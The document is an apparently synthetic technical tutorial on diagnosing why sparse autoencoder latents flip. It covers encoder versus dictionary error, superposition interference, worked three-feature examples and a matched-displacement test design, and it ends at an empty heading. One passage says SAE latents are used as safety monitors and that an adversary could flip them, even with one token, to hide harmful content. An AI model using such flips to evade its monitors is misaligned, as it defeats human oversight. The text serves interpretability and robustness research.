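# How to test whether unstable sparse autoencoder latents come from the encoder or from the model

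## Sparse autoencoders, superposition and unstable latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It converts each state, a dense list of numbers with no obvious meaning, into a short list of active units called latents. Many latents respond to something a person can describe, such as French place names or expressions of doubt. Researchers use them to study what a model represents and to monitor for particular content while the model runs. But latents can be unstable, switching on or off after small changes to the text that don't seem to affect its substance. The cause may lie in the SAE or in the underlying model.

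### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers that come between the words going into a model and the words coming out.

When a model processes the sentence "The train to Paris was late because of the snow", a middle layer produces an activation vector $h$ at the word "snow", with perhaps several thousand entries. As Mallagundla and Patel (2026) explain in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, $h$ depends on "snow" and every token before it, but on nothing after it. Replacing "late" with "delayed" therefore changes $h$.

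Most work on SAEs assumes that an activation is a weighted sum of directions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the assumption as

$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i v_i .$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction for one feature, and $a_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current input. At "snow", the strength might be large for weather, moderate for rail travel, and zero for nearly every other feature. If two inputs differ only in how strongly they involve weather, their activations should differ by a multiple of the weather direction. Only the sum is linear, and working out from the text that a sentence concerns weather can take any amount of nonlinear computation, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

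A feature, in this sense, is a property that the model itself represents, whether or not an SAE has found it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak version of the linear picture, in which some concepts have their own direction, from a strong version, in which all concepts do. They find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat the linear picture as a useful approximation. Any test that starts from the sum above has the same weaknesses.

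### Superposition and interference

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and language models appear to need many more. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions while its vocabulary has more than 128,000 tokens. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. A little overlap is enough in high-dimensional spaces because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. The drawback, according to Elhage and colleagues, is that one active feature looks like other features being slightly active.

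A short derivation gives the size of that price. Let every $v_i$ have length one, and read feature $j$ in the simplest way, by projecting the activation onto its direction:

$$v_j^\top h = \sum_i a_i\, v_j^\top v_i = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first step substitutes the weighted sum for $h$, and the second uses $v_j^\top v_j = 1$. The reading is the true strength $a_j$ plus interference. Every other active feature adds its own strength times its overlap with $v_j$ to the interference. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it can be positive or negative.

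For example, suppose that at "snow" the weather feature has strength 4, the rail travel feature has strength 3, and a skiing feature is absent, so its strength is 0. Let the skiing direction overlap with the weather direction by 0.3 and with the rail travel direction by 0.1. The reading for skiing is then $0 + 4 \times 0.3 + 3 \times 0.1 = 1.5$, although the sentence has nothing to do with skiing.

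When there are more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a lower bound on these overlaps. For $M$ unit directions in $d$ dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of different features, total at least $M(M-d)/d$. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is therefore at least about 0.015. A single overlap of that size hardly matters, and the sum usually stays small too because features are sparse, meaning that very few are active on any one input. With fifty active features of equal strength and overlaps of that size and random sign, the interference would be roughly a tenth of one feature's strength. Real overlaps may be less even, because, as Stevinson and colleagues note, classes with similar meanings can share structure, which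 brings their directions closer together.

A better method of reading the activation might remove this kind of interference, but sometimes the activation no longer contains the information needed to do so. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair overlaps by $-\tfrac12$. If only one is active, with strength $t$, the three readings are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the true strengths exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, they cancel and the activation $h$ is zero, just as it is when none is active. No method can tell those two cases apart from $h$ alone.

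Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can have other causes. Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which two perpendicular features are rotated 45 degrees relative to the neurons, so each neuron responds to both features even though the features do not overlap.

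### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE attempts to run the weighted sum backwards. Starting from $h$, it looks for a small number of directions and strengths that rebuild $h$. It has two parts, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write in the standard form (with $z$ here for the code):

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

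The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a rule $\sigma$ that sets most entries to zero. The result is the code $z$, which has one entry per latent, and its non-zero entries form the support. The decoder adds up one direction per active latent, weighted by the latent's value, to give the reconstruction $\hat h$. The directions for all the latents are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and make up the dictionary. There are many more latents than activation dimensions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents.

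Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that $\hat h$ is close to $h$ while few latents are active. The original method minimizes $\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$, where the second term penalizes the total size of the code and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The model's true directions $v_i$ are unknown and do not appear in this formula, so training does not guarantee that each latent corresponds to a feature, as intended.

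The encoder faces the interference problem too. Write $e_j$ for row $j$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_j$ for its bias. The number that latent $j$ receives before the rule $\sigma$, its pre-activation, is

$$p_j = e_j^\top h + b_j = \sum_i a_i\,(e_j^\top v_i) + b_j .$$

The row $e_j$ need not point along any feature or decoder column, so training can adjust it to reduce the worst overlaps, but not to remove them all. Reading every feature without interference would require $e_j^\top v_i$ to be one for the matching feature and zero for all others, which no set of rows can achieve when there are more features than dimensions. The rule $\sigma$ must handle the remaining interference, and three rules are common.

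The oldest is ReLU, which keeps positive pre-activations and replaces negative ones with zero: $z_j = \max(0, p_j)$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe its weakness. When a feature is absent, the pre-activation is low but not always negative, as one would expect if other features leak into it, and ReLU lets those false positives through. Lowering the bias removes them, but it also lowers the value of every latent that is rightly active. Their alternative, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_j > 0$:

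$$z_j = \begin{cases} p_j & \text{if } p_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With JumpReLU, a latent is active when its pre-activation exceeds the threshold, and its value is then the unchanged pre-activation. TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, has no thresholds. It keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150 according to the survey by Barez and colleagues. Public SAE collections use both of these newer rules, with JumpReLU in Gemma Scope and TopK in Llama Scope.

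If a skiing latent's pre-activation equals the earlier skiing reading of 1.5, the latent is wrongly active under ReLU but inactive under JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.6. Suppose that changing "late" to "delayed" raises the strength of weather from 4 to 4.4. The skiing pre-activation becomes $4.4 \times 0.3 + 3 \times 0.1 = 1.62$, and the JumpReLU latent jumps from 0 to 1.62. Under TopK, skiing is active if 1.62 is among the $k$ largest pre-activations, and it can become inactive again without any change in its own pre-activation if another latent rises past it.

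### Why the encoder is "amortized"

There is an older way to find a code. Sparse coding, the field from which SAEs descend, treats each activation as a new problem. With the dictionary fixed, it searches for the code that solves

$$\min_{z \ge 0}\; \|h - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{dec}}\, z\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

A typical solver starts with all latents at zero and updates them in rounds. Each round, it computes the part of $h$ that the current code does not reconstruct, raises the latents whose directions match that remainder, and shrinks all values slightly, setting the small ones to exactly zero. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) names ISTA and FISTA as standard algorithms of this kind.

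The repetition matters because several latents can match the same part of the activation, and later rounds turn off those that the others make redundant. Suppose the dictionary contains the true directions for weather, rail travel and skiing. In the first round, all three latents match $h$ to some degree. Once the contributions of weather and rail travel are subtracted, almost nothing remains along the skiing direction, so the skiing latent falls to zero whether the strength of weather is 4 or 4.4.

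An SAE encoder learns during training to predict the code from the activation, so each new activation needs only a single pass instead of the repeated rounds of an iterative solver. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, call this amortized inference, because the computation used to learn the encoder is spread over every later input. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that encoders with ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK each amount to one step of a sparse coding solver, with their own weights, which training adjusts to make up for the missing steps.

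However, the encoder may return a worse code than a full search would, as Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) note in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. This shortfall is called the amortization gap, and O'Neill and colleagues prove that an encoder of this form must have one under certain conditions.

The full search can solve the minimization problem better without giving a better account of what the model uses. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried several classic methods before settling on the simple encoder, partly because they had eight billion activations to process. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong", able to recover features from an activation that the model itself cannot read. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and the model's layers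 are certainly not doing it. An SAE encoder has much the same form as a layer of the model, so it should be about as powerful.

### Flips

Let $z$ be the code for an original activation and $z'$ the code for a perturbed one, for instance the activations at "snow" before and after the change from "late" to "delayed". Latent $j$ flips if it is active in exactly one of the two:

$$\text{flip}_j(z, z') = \mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[z_j > 0] \neq \mathbb{1}[z'_j > 0]\,\big].$$

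*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for attempts to switch one chosen latent. Summing over all latents gives the number of flips between two codes.

Under this definition, only switching on or off counts as a flip, so a latent that goes from 0.01 to zero has flipped, while one that drops from 50 to 5 has not. How much a flip means therefore depends on the activation rule. With ReLU, a latent can flip at a value close to zero, where it contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction. With JumpReLU, every flip is a jump of at least $\theta_j$. With TopK, the support has a fixed size as long as all $k$ surviving values are positive, so each latent that switches off is replaced by another that switches on, and a count of flips always includes both.

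Flips matter because people already rely on latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes using them to characterize safety-relevant behavior in its models and as probes to monitor transcripts, and Mallagundla and Patel point to a production system at Rakuten that flags personal data token by token. If a latent labeled "weather" stops activating while the text is still about weather, an explanation that relies on it is wrong and a monitor that relies on it misses what it should detect. Li and colleagues add that someone could cause this deliberately to hide harmful content, and that changing one token can be enough.

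Suppose the weather latent is active at "snow" in "The train to Paris was late because of the snow", but inactive when we replace "late" with "delayed". Both sentences are about the weather. The activation may contain as much of the weather feature as before, in which case the encoder missed it or the dictionary has no good direction for it. Or the new word may have changed the activation itself, either because what the model represents really shifted or because other features overlap with weather. The code looks the same in all of these cases, so we can't tell from it whether the SAE or the activation caused the latent to flip.

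## The possible causes of a flip and what each predicts

The obvious check on an unstable latent is whether the model changed too. Li and colleagues ran this check after replacing single tokens to disrupt the codes of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. On Gemma 2 9B, the overlap between the most active latents before and after the replacement fell to roughly 20 to 30%. They then applied linear probes directly to the model's activations. These are simple classifiers that each detect one concept, such as whether a prompt is harmful or whether a headline is about business. On 600 perturbed prompts per probe, the share of prompts where the probe missed its concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by less than 2.5. They concluded that the attacks leave the model's representations largely intact, which implies that the instability comes from the SAE.

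That conclusion is too coarse. A probe tracks one broad concept, while an SAE has thousands of latents, so many narrower features can change while a prompt remains harmful. Some of the flips may therefore be correct. If the SAE is at fault, the remedy depends on which part failed. A bad encoder can be replaced with a slower solver that uses the existing dictionary, but a bad dictionary means training a new SAE. "The model changed" is just as vague, because it could mean either interference or a real shift in content.

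### Four causes

**Encoder error** is a flip that appears in the encoder's code but not in the re-optimized code, which a solver computes for the same activation and dictionary. It is most likely when a latent is close to its cutoff. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. For rare latents, those active on 0.5% to 5% of GPT-2 activations, this rate fell from 0.645 to 0.497 when $k$, the number of latents that TopK keeps, was raised from 32 to 128. Dictionary size made almost no difference. Of the active latents nearest the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. In the paper's account, other latents can outrank a latent even if the evidence for it is still there.

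A thin margin doesn't establish encoder error, though, because any small change in the activation can flip a latent near the cutoff, whatever caused the change. Huang and colleagues also warn that some rare latents may track details of wording that a paraphrase changes.

**Dictionary error** is a flip that arises because the SAE's learned directions do not match the model's features. A direction may be slightly tilted, missing, or a blend of two features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) traces incorrect directions to training with the wrong number of active latents. Another form is absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a more general one. For example, if a dictionary has a latent for "yellow shovel", its "shovel" latent might stay off whenever the shovel is yellow.

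In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether the latents for a thing stay active when a description is added. They put one to five adjectives before a noun in the sentence "This is a …" and compared the latents active at the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the original latents switched off. Absorption could explain this, but SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed broadly the same pattern. Bolik and colleagues think interference alone is unlikely to account for losses this large, so the cause remains open. In TopK SAEs, part of the loss is mechanical because the number of active latents is fixed, so each latent that switches on displaces another.

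**Model-side interference** comes from overlap between the model's own features, and it has two forms that a test may treat very differently.

In a stray write, an earlier layer misreads the activation and writes the mistake back into it. For example, if a layer treats the false skiing reading of 1.5 from the sentence about the train to Paris as real, it may add a component along the skiing direction, and the next layer then receives an activation that does contain skiing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes how such errors could accumulate from layer to layer under attack. Models can learn negative biases that suppress weak readings, but an attacker can combine many small contributions until they exceed the bias. The toy models used to test the effect of superposition have a single hidden layer, so those experiments do not measure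 whether errors accumulate in deeper networks.

In the other form, a look-alike sum, the model correctly activates several features, and their sum happens to lie almost exactly where a different feature would put the activation. This is unusual on ordinary text because few features are active at once. But Stevinson and colleagues point out that an adversary can activate features in combinations that natural data never produces, so look-alike sums should be more common in studies that use optimized attacks than in those that use paraphrases.

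**Genuine change** is a flip that reflects a change in what the model represents. This can happen even when the text still contains the relevant content. Bolik and colleagues ran the same SAE on earlier layers and found that, in the middle of the network, roughly 60% of the latents lost at the noun had been active earlier. The model may have already used that information and stopped representing it, in which case the latent should switch off.

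### A worked example with three features

Put three features in a plane, each with a direction of length one:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = (0.6,\,0.8), \qquad d_3 = (-0.6,\,0.8).$$

The overlap is 0.6 between $d_1$ and $d_2$, $-0.6$ between $d_1$ and $d_3$, and 0.28 between $d_2$ and $d_3$. Suppose the SAE has learned all three directions perfectly, so there is no dictionary error at first. Its encoder projects the activation onto each direction and switches a latent on when the projection exceeds 0.65. This is JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents. According to *Sparse but Wrong*, a BatchTopK SAE (a variant of TopK that selects latents across a whole batch) also takes this form after training.

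The re-optimized code solves the earlier sparse coding problem, known as a non-negative Lasso, with a penalty of 0.1 and the squared error halved:

$$\min_{z \ge 0}\; \tfrac12 \Big\| h - \sum_j z_j d_j \Big\|_2^2 + 0.1 \sum_j z_j .$$

We can check a proposed solution using the remainder $r = h - \sum_j z_j d_j$, the part of the activation that the code does not reconstruct. At the optimum, $d_j^\top r$ equals 0.1 for every active latent and is at most 0.1 for every inactive one.

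When feature 1 is active alone at strength 1, $h = d_1$. Its projections onto $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are 1, 0.60 and $-0.60$, and the encoder switches on only latent 1. The Lasso code is $(0.9, 0, 0)$, which leaves a remainder of $0.1\,d_1$. The remainder's projections onto the same three directions are exactly 0.1, 0.06 and $-0.06$, so the code passes the check. The penalty reduces the strength by 0.1, but both methods give the same support.

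**In Case A, feature 1 gets slightly stronger**, so $h = 1.1\,d_1$. Latent 2's projection rises from 0.60 to 0.66 and crosses the threshold, so latent 2 turns on in the encoder's code. The Lasso code is $(1.0, 0, 0)$. The remainder is still $0.1\,d_1$, and its match with $d_2$ stays at 0.06 however strong feature 1 becomes, because the solver subtracts latent 1's contribution before computing the match. The flip occurs only in the encoder's code, so it is encoder error.

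A higher threshold would only move the errors to other inputs. At 0.70 the encoder gets Case A right, but it fails again when feature 1 has a strength of 1.2, because latent 2's projection is then 0.72. It also misses feature 2 when that feature is present on its own at strength 0.68, which the old threshold would have caught.

**Case B: feature 3 joins feature 1.** Add feature 3 at strength 0.8:

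$$h = d_1 + 0.8\,d_3 = (0.52,\; 0.64).$$

The projections are 0.52, 0.824 and 0.20, so the encoder switches latent 1 off and latent 2 on. The Lasso code is $(0, 0.724, 0)$, with the same support. Its remainder is about $(0.086, 0.061)$, whose inner products are 0.086 with $d_1$, 0.1 with $d_2$ and just below zero with $d_3$, which confirms that the code is optimal. Both codes contain only feature 2, but the features actually present are 1 and 3. The input did change, but the change appears in the wrong latents.

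A better solver can't repair this. The true code, $(1, 0, 0.8)$, rebuilds $h$ perfectly and costs 0.18 under the objective, all of it penalty. The false code leaves a small error and costs only about 0.078. Removing the penalty does not single out the true code either, because

$$d_1 + 0.8\,d_3 \;=\; 0.04\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2 .$$

Both sides rebuild the activation exactly with two latents, so accuracy and sparsity can't show which code is the true one. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) gives a standard condition that rules out such ties. Codes with at most $k$ active latents are unique if every set of $2k$ or fewer dictionary directions is linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero only when all the weights are zero. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so the condition fails here for codes with two active latents. Exact ties should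 be much rarer in real activations, which have thousands of dimensions. But a near match can cause the same problem, as in Case B, where the Lasso's answer does not rebuild $h$ exactly.

The same plane can show the other causes. For dictionary error, we can rotate the learned version of $d_1$ three degrees away from $d_2$ and repeat Case A. When feature 1 strengthens from 1 to 1.1, the remainder's match with $d_2$ rises from 0.099 to 0.104. This is above 0.1, so latent 2 now switches on in the Lasso code as well, at a value of only 0.005. The true directions would have given no flip. A researcher who relied on re-optimization alone would still see the flip and might attribute it to the model, when the cause is a three-degree error in an SAE direction.

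Suppose a stray write from an earlier layer adds $0.3\,d_2$ to an activation that should be $d_1$, giving $h = (1.18, 0.24)$. Latent 2's projection is 0.90, the Lasso code is about $(0.94, 0.24, 0)$, and both methods correctly report that the activation contains features 1 and 2. If the text had really introduced feature 2 at strength 0.3, the activation would have been identical, but the flip would have reflected a real change in the text.

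### Superposition is behind encoder errors too

Encoder error can depend on the model as well as the SAE. Case A, for example, depends on the overlap of 0.6 between two of the model's features. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ were perpendicular, latent 2's projection would have stayed at zero at any strength of feature 1.

The amortization gap theorem of O'Neill and colleagues makes the dependence precise. Suppose a ReLU encoder returns the exact code whenever one or two features are active. When feature $i$ is active alone, latent $i$ must equal its strength, and every other latent's pre-activation must be zero or less. When feature $j$ is also active, latent $i$ must still equal the strength of feature $i$. Pre-activations add up, so feature $j$ must contribute exactly zero to latent $i$. The same holds for every pair, so the encoder must read every feature without interference, which no set of encoder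 rows can do when features outnumber dimensions. If the feature directions are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as features, suitable rows exist and there is no contradiction.

This worst-case result guarantees that the encoder fails on some sparse code, but O'Neill and colleagues accept that an encoder may still do well on most codes from a typical distribution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that, with a million features of which 100 are active at once, a nonlinear solver needs about 920 dimensions to recover the code, while a purely linear method needs about 20,000. A typical model with 4,096 dimensions falls between the two. An SAE encoder is not purely linear, because it applies a threshold at the end, so these figures only indicate where a one-pass method is likely to struggle.

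Gorton and Lewis describe the same dilemma that choosing a threshold poses in Case A. They argue that when superposition is dense, an SAE must either sometimes report other features alongside a strongly active one or ignore weak features. They trained SAEs on versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that had received different amounts of adversarial training, and the SAEs for the more robust versions gave better reconstructions at the same sparsity. They read this as a sign that adversarial training reduces superposition, though they could not directly measure superposition in a real network.

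Encoder errors and model-side interference should both become more common as features overlap more, so finding more flips where overlap is higher does not show that the flips come from the model.

### What each cause predicts

Five kinds of evidence can help separate the causes. Activation displacement is how far $h$ moves, compared with the distance between activations for texts that differ in content. The re-optimized code shows whether the flip survives a proper search with the same dictionary. A second SAE, trained independently on the same activations, shows whether a matching latent also flips. Known features provide the true strengths and directions, but only in synthetic data and toy models, where the researcher sets them. Model behavior shows whether the output changes in the way the flip would suggest, which researchers can test by patching (replacing part of an activation and observing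 the effect).

Each cell in the table gives the expected result when one cause acts alone. A dagger (†) marks a result that at least one other cause in the same column also predicts.

| Cause | Activation displacement | Re-optimized code | Second SAE | Known features | Model behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder error | Small † | No flip | Often no matching flip † | Feature unchanged; no flip with the true directions † | No matching change † |
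| Dictionary error | Small † | Flip remains † | Often no matching flip † | Feature unchanged; no flip with the true directions † | No matching change † |
| Model-side interference: stray write | Clear † | Flip remains † | Matching flip † | Feature changed in the activation, but should not have, given the input | Changes as the flip suggests † |
| Model-side interference: look-alike sum | Clear † | Flip remains † | Matching flip † | Feature unchanged; flip remains even with the true directions | Depends on how later layers read the activation |
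| Genuine change | Clear † | Flip remains † | Matching flip † | Feature changed, as it should have, given the input | Changes as the flip suggests † |

Displacement is the least reliable column in the table for identifying the cause of a flip, and the direction in which $h$ moves is more informative than the distance. A weak feature can appear with a small displacement, and a large increase in a feature that was already active can produce only encoder errors. In the plane, the displacements do fit the table, since $h$ moved by 0.1 in Case A, by 0.3 in the stray write and by 0.8 in Case B.

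Re-optimization is the only column where encoder error predicts a different result from the other causes. But the exact sparse code can also be sensitive to small changes in the activation. Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, show that when two latents are both active, moving the activation slightly along the difference between their directions changes the exact code by $1/\sqrt{1-\text{overlap}}$ times as much. For $d_1$ and $d_2$ that factor is about 1.58, and it grows without limit as the overlap approaches one. In experiments on handwritten digits, exact codes changed more when the digit was slightly warped but still recognizable than when a different image was blended in. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) gives conditions under which a code stays sparse despite a bounded perturbation. These conditions require a gap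 between the penalty and the inactive latents' match with the remainder. At $h = d_1$, the gap is $0.1 - 0.06 = 0.04$. When the gap is narrow, the re-optimized code can flip because the exact solution is itself sensitive to small changes.

Agreement from a second SAE doesn't rule out an encoder error, because a second encoder of the same type faces the same overlap of 0.6 and may well repeat the mistake in Case A. Disagreement is ambiguous too. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's latents stay the same when only the random seed of training changes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure for 96 SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 activations, where a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. The latents that almost never reappeared had little individual effect on the model's predictions,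 but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. A missing counterpart may therefore mean that the two SAEs divided the same region differently, and that neither is simply wrong.

The look-alike sum's entry under model behavior is uncertain because later layers receive the same ambiguous activation as the SAE. A layer that reads feature 2 by projection gets 0.824 in Case B and may act as though the feature were present. Another layer might respond correctly to features 1 and 3 if its weights suit that combination. If the output changed, the flip would look genuine even though the input never contained feature 2.

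Stray writes and genuine changes are the hardest pair to separate because they differ only in the column for known features. In a toy model, the researcher knows which features the input should activate. Stevinson and colleagues used this in their synthetic task. They recomputed the correct class after every perturbation and counted an attack as successful only if that class had stayed the same. Nobody knows which features an input should activate in a language model, so if latent 2 switches on because the activation has gained $0.3\,d_2$, someone has to read the two texts and judge whether feature 2 belongs in the second one.

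## Changing the input and changing the activation

When an edit to a text flips a latent, it does so in two steps. The model first turns the edit into a displacement $\delta = h' - h$, where $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ is the perturbed one. The SAE then maps $h'$ to a different code than $h$. Editing the text (an input-space perturbation) tests both steps together. Because the SAE receives only activations, we can also test the second step alone by adding a vector directly to $h$ (an activation-space perturbation).

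If an edit causes $N$ flips, then

$$\frac{N}{\text{edit}} \;=\; \frac{\|\delta\|}{\text{edit}} \times \frac{N}{\|\delta\|} .$$

The first factor on the right depends only on the model, while the second depends on the SAE and on the direction in which the model moved the activation. A study that reports only $N$ can't show whether many latents flipped because the model moved the activation far after a small edit, or because the SAE flips many latents even when the activation moves only a short distance.

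### The matched-displacement design

The design measures both factors on the same examples.

1. Edit a text, run the model on both versions, and save $h$ and $h'$ at the SAE's layer and at the same word. If the edit changes the number of tokens, realign the two versions first.
2. Compute $\|\delta\|$ and divide it by the average distance between activations from unrelated texts at that layer. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, measured an average distance of 81.59 at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, so a displacement of length 8 there covers about a tenth of the way to an unrelated context.
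3. Encode $h$ and $h'$, list the latents that flipped, and record how far each latent was from its cutoff at $h$.
4. Build control vectors of length $\|\delta\|$, add each to $h$, and encode the result.
5. Repeat with $\delta$ and the controls scaled to several lengths, and compare flips at equal length.

The last step is necessary because the number of flips does not grow in proportion to displacement. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the pre-activation of latent $j$ at a fraction $t$ of the way from $h$ to $h'$ is $p_j + t\, e_j^\top \delta$. This is linear in $t$, so each latent crosses its threshold at most once, and the number of flips never falls as $t$ increases, but it may rise in jumps. With TopK, a latent can switch off and on again as its rank among the pre-activations changes.

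Four kinds of control vector are useful.

**Random vectors** have entries drawn independently from a normal distribution. In $d$ dimensions, a random vector of length $r$ typically changes a pre-activation by about $r\|e_j\|/\sqrt d$. With 4,096 dimensions and an encoder row of length one, that is $r/64$. Random vectors mostly flip latents that were already close to their cutoff, so they measure how many latents are that close. They represent real displacements poorly because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim found that purely random vectors changed GPT-2's predictions less than vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations.

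**Sums of decoder directions** imitate new content. Adding the directions for "yellow" and "metal" should switch on those two latents and leave the rest unchanged, so only flips among the rest count as side effects. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that "bags of SAE latents" approximate real activations poorly because the relationships between latents matter. It is therefore better to add latents that occur together in real codes, at their usual strengths.

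**Displacements from unrelated pairs** come from making the same kind of edit to other texts. They are the most informative of the four because they are distributed like real displacements but their content is unrelated to the text under study. Using the vector from $h$ to some other activation instead is a mistake, because that vector subtracts $h$ itself. Lee and Heimersheim showed that such vectors change the model's predictions more than the difference between two other activations does, and they criticized an earlier baseline for this reason. In an SAE, subtracting part of $h$ weakens every feature present and can switch latents off without adding any content.

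**Vectors chosen by gradient** give the worst case. For a single latent with ReLU or JumpReLU, no search is needed. The change in its pre-activation, $e_j^\top\delta$, is at most $\|e_j\|\,\|\delta\|$, and it reaches that limit when $\delta$ points along the encoder row. The shortest displacement that can flip latent $j$ therefore has length

$$r_j = \frac{|p_j - \theta_j|}{\|e_j\|},$$

with $\theta_j = 0$ for ReLU. For TopK, or to flip many latents at once, a researcher can follow the gradient of a smoothed flip count while holding the length of the vector fixed.

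An added vector can also make the activation longer or shorter, which scales every projection at once. Since $\|h+\delta\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2h^\top\delta + \|\delta\|^2$, a control that matches both the length of $\delta$ and its inner product with $h$ gives an activation exactly as long as the real $h'$. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, use a simpler method that keeps the length of $h$ constant. They rotate $h$ by an angle $\alpha$ toward a chosen direction:

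$$h(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,h + \sin(\alpha)\,\|h\|\,\frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|},$$

where $d_\perp$ is the part of the direction perpendicular to $h$. The resulting displacement has length $2\|h\|\sin(\alpha/2)$, so we can choose $\alpha$ to match $\|\delta\|$.

In Case A of the three-feature plane, the activation moved from $d_1$ to $1.1\,d_1$, a displacement of 0.1, and latent 2 switched on. Latent 2 started at 0.60 with a threshold of 0.65, so the shortest displacement that could switch it on was 0.05, along $d_2$, half the length of the real one. A random vector of length 0.1 switches it on if the vector lies within 60 degrees of $d_2$, as a third of all directions in the plane do. Adding $0.1\,d_3$ raises latent 2 to only 0.628, which doesn't switch it on. Since many random displacements of the same length would have had the same effect as the real one, latent 2 was too close to its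 threshold for its state to mean much.

### What the two measurements can show

Many flips at a tiny displacement suggest that the SAE is causing them, since the model's activation has hardly moved. But a weak feature can appear or disappear within a tiny displacement. In a layer where unrelated activations are 80 apart, a feature that appears at strength 2 moves the activation by only a fortieth of that distance, and its latent should switch on. If the displacements from unrelated pairs cause about as many flips as the real displacement, the SAE is unstable around $h$ regardless of the edit. If the real displacement causes many more, its direction matters. The model may have moved along real features, or the edit may have exploited a weakness in the encoder, which is likely if someone chose the edit by attacking the SAE.

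A large displacement after a small edit suggests that the model amplified the edit, but not necessarily that it made an error. Inserting "never" before "late" in the sentence about the train to Paris changes only one word but should move the activation a long way. Stray writes from earlier layers could move it just as far. A large displacement also doesn't rule out a fault in the SAE, because a bad encoder makes mistakes on distant activations as well as nearby ones.

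How much a model amplifies a perturbation seems to depend on the perturbation. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, replaced single tokens with their nearest neighbors in a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews. The distance between the original and perturbed states grew at every layer except the last. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, by contrast, added small vectors at an early layer of Gemma 2 9B and found that late layers hardly responded until the vectors passed a certain size. A token replacement is probably a larger and more meaningful change than those small vectors, so the results need not conflict. Researchers therefore have to measure the displacement at the SAE's layer, because they can't infer it from the size of the edit.

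The growth that Conti and colleagues found also matters for any claim about depth. If the same edit moves deeper activations further, flip rates will rise with depth even if every layer's SAE is equally stable. But Conti and colleagues did not measure distances relative to the typical distance at each layer, so part of the growth may come from a change in the overall scale of the activations.

Neither measurement separates encoder error from dictionary error, because both start from the encoder's code. The three-degree rotation that turned Case A into a dictionary error left the encoder row for latent 2 unchanged, so every number in the matched-displacement test stayed the same. Telling the two errors apart requires re-optimizing the code for each perturbed activation.

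### Replacing one token

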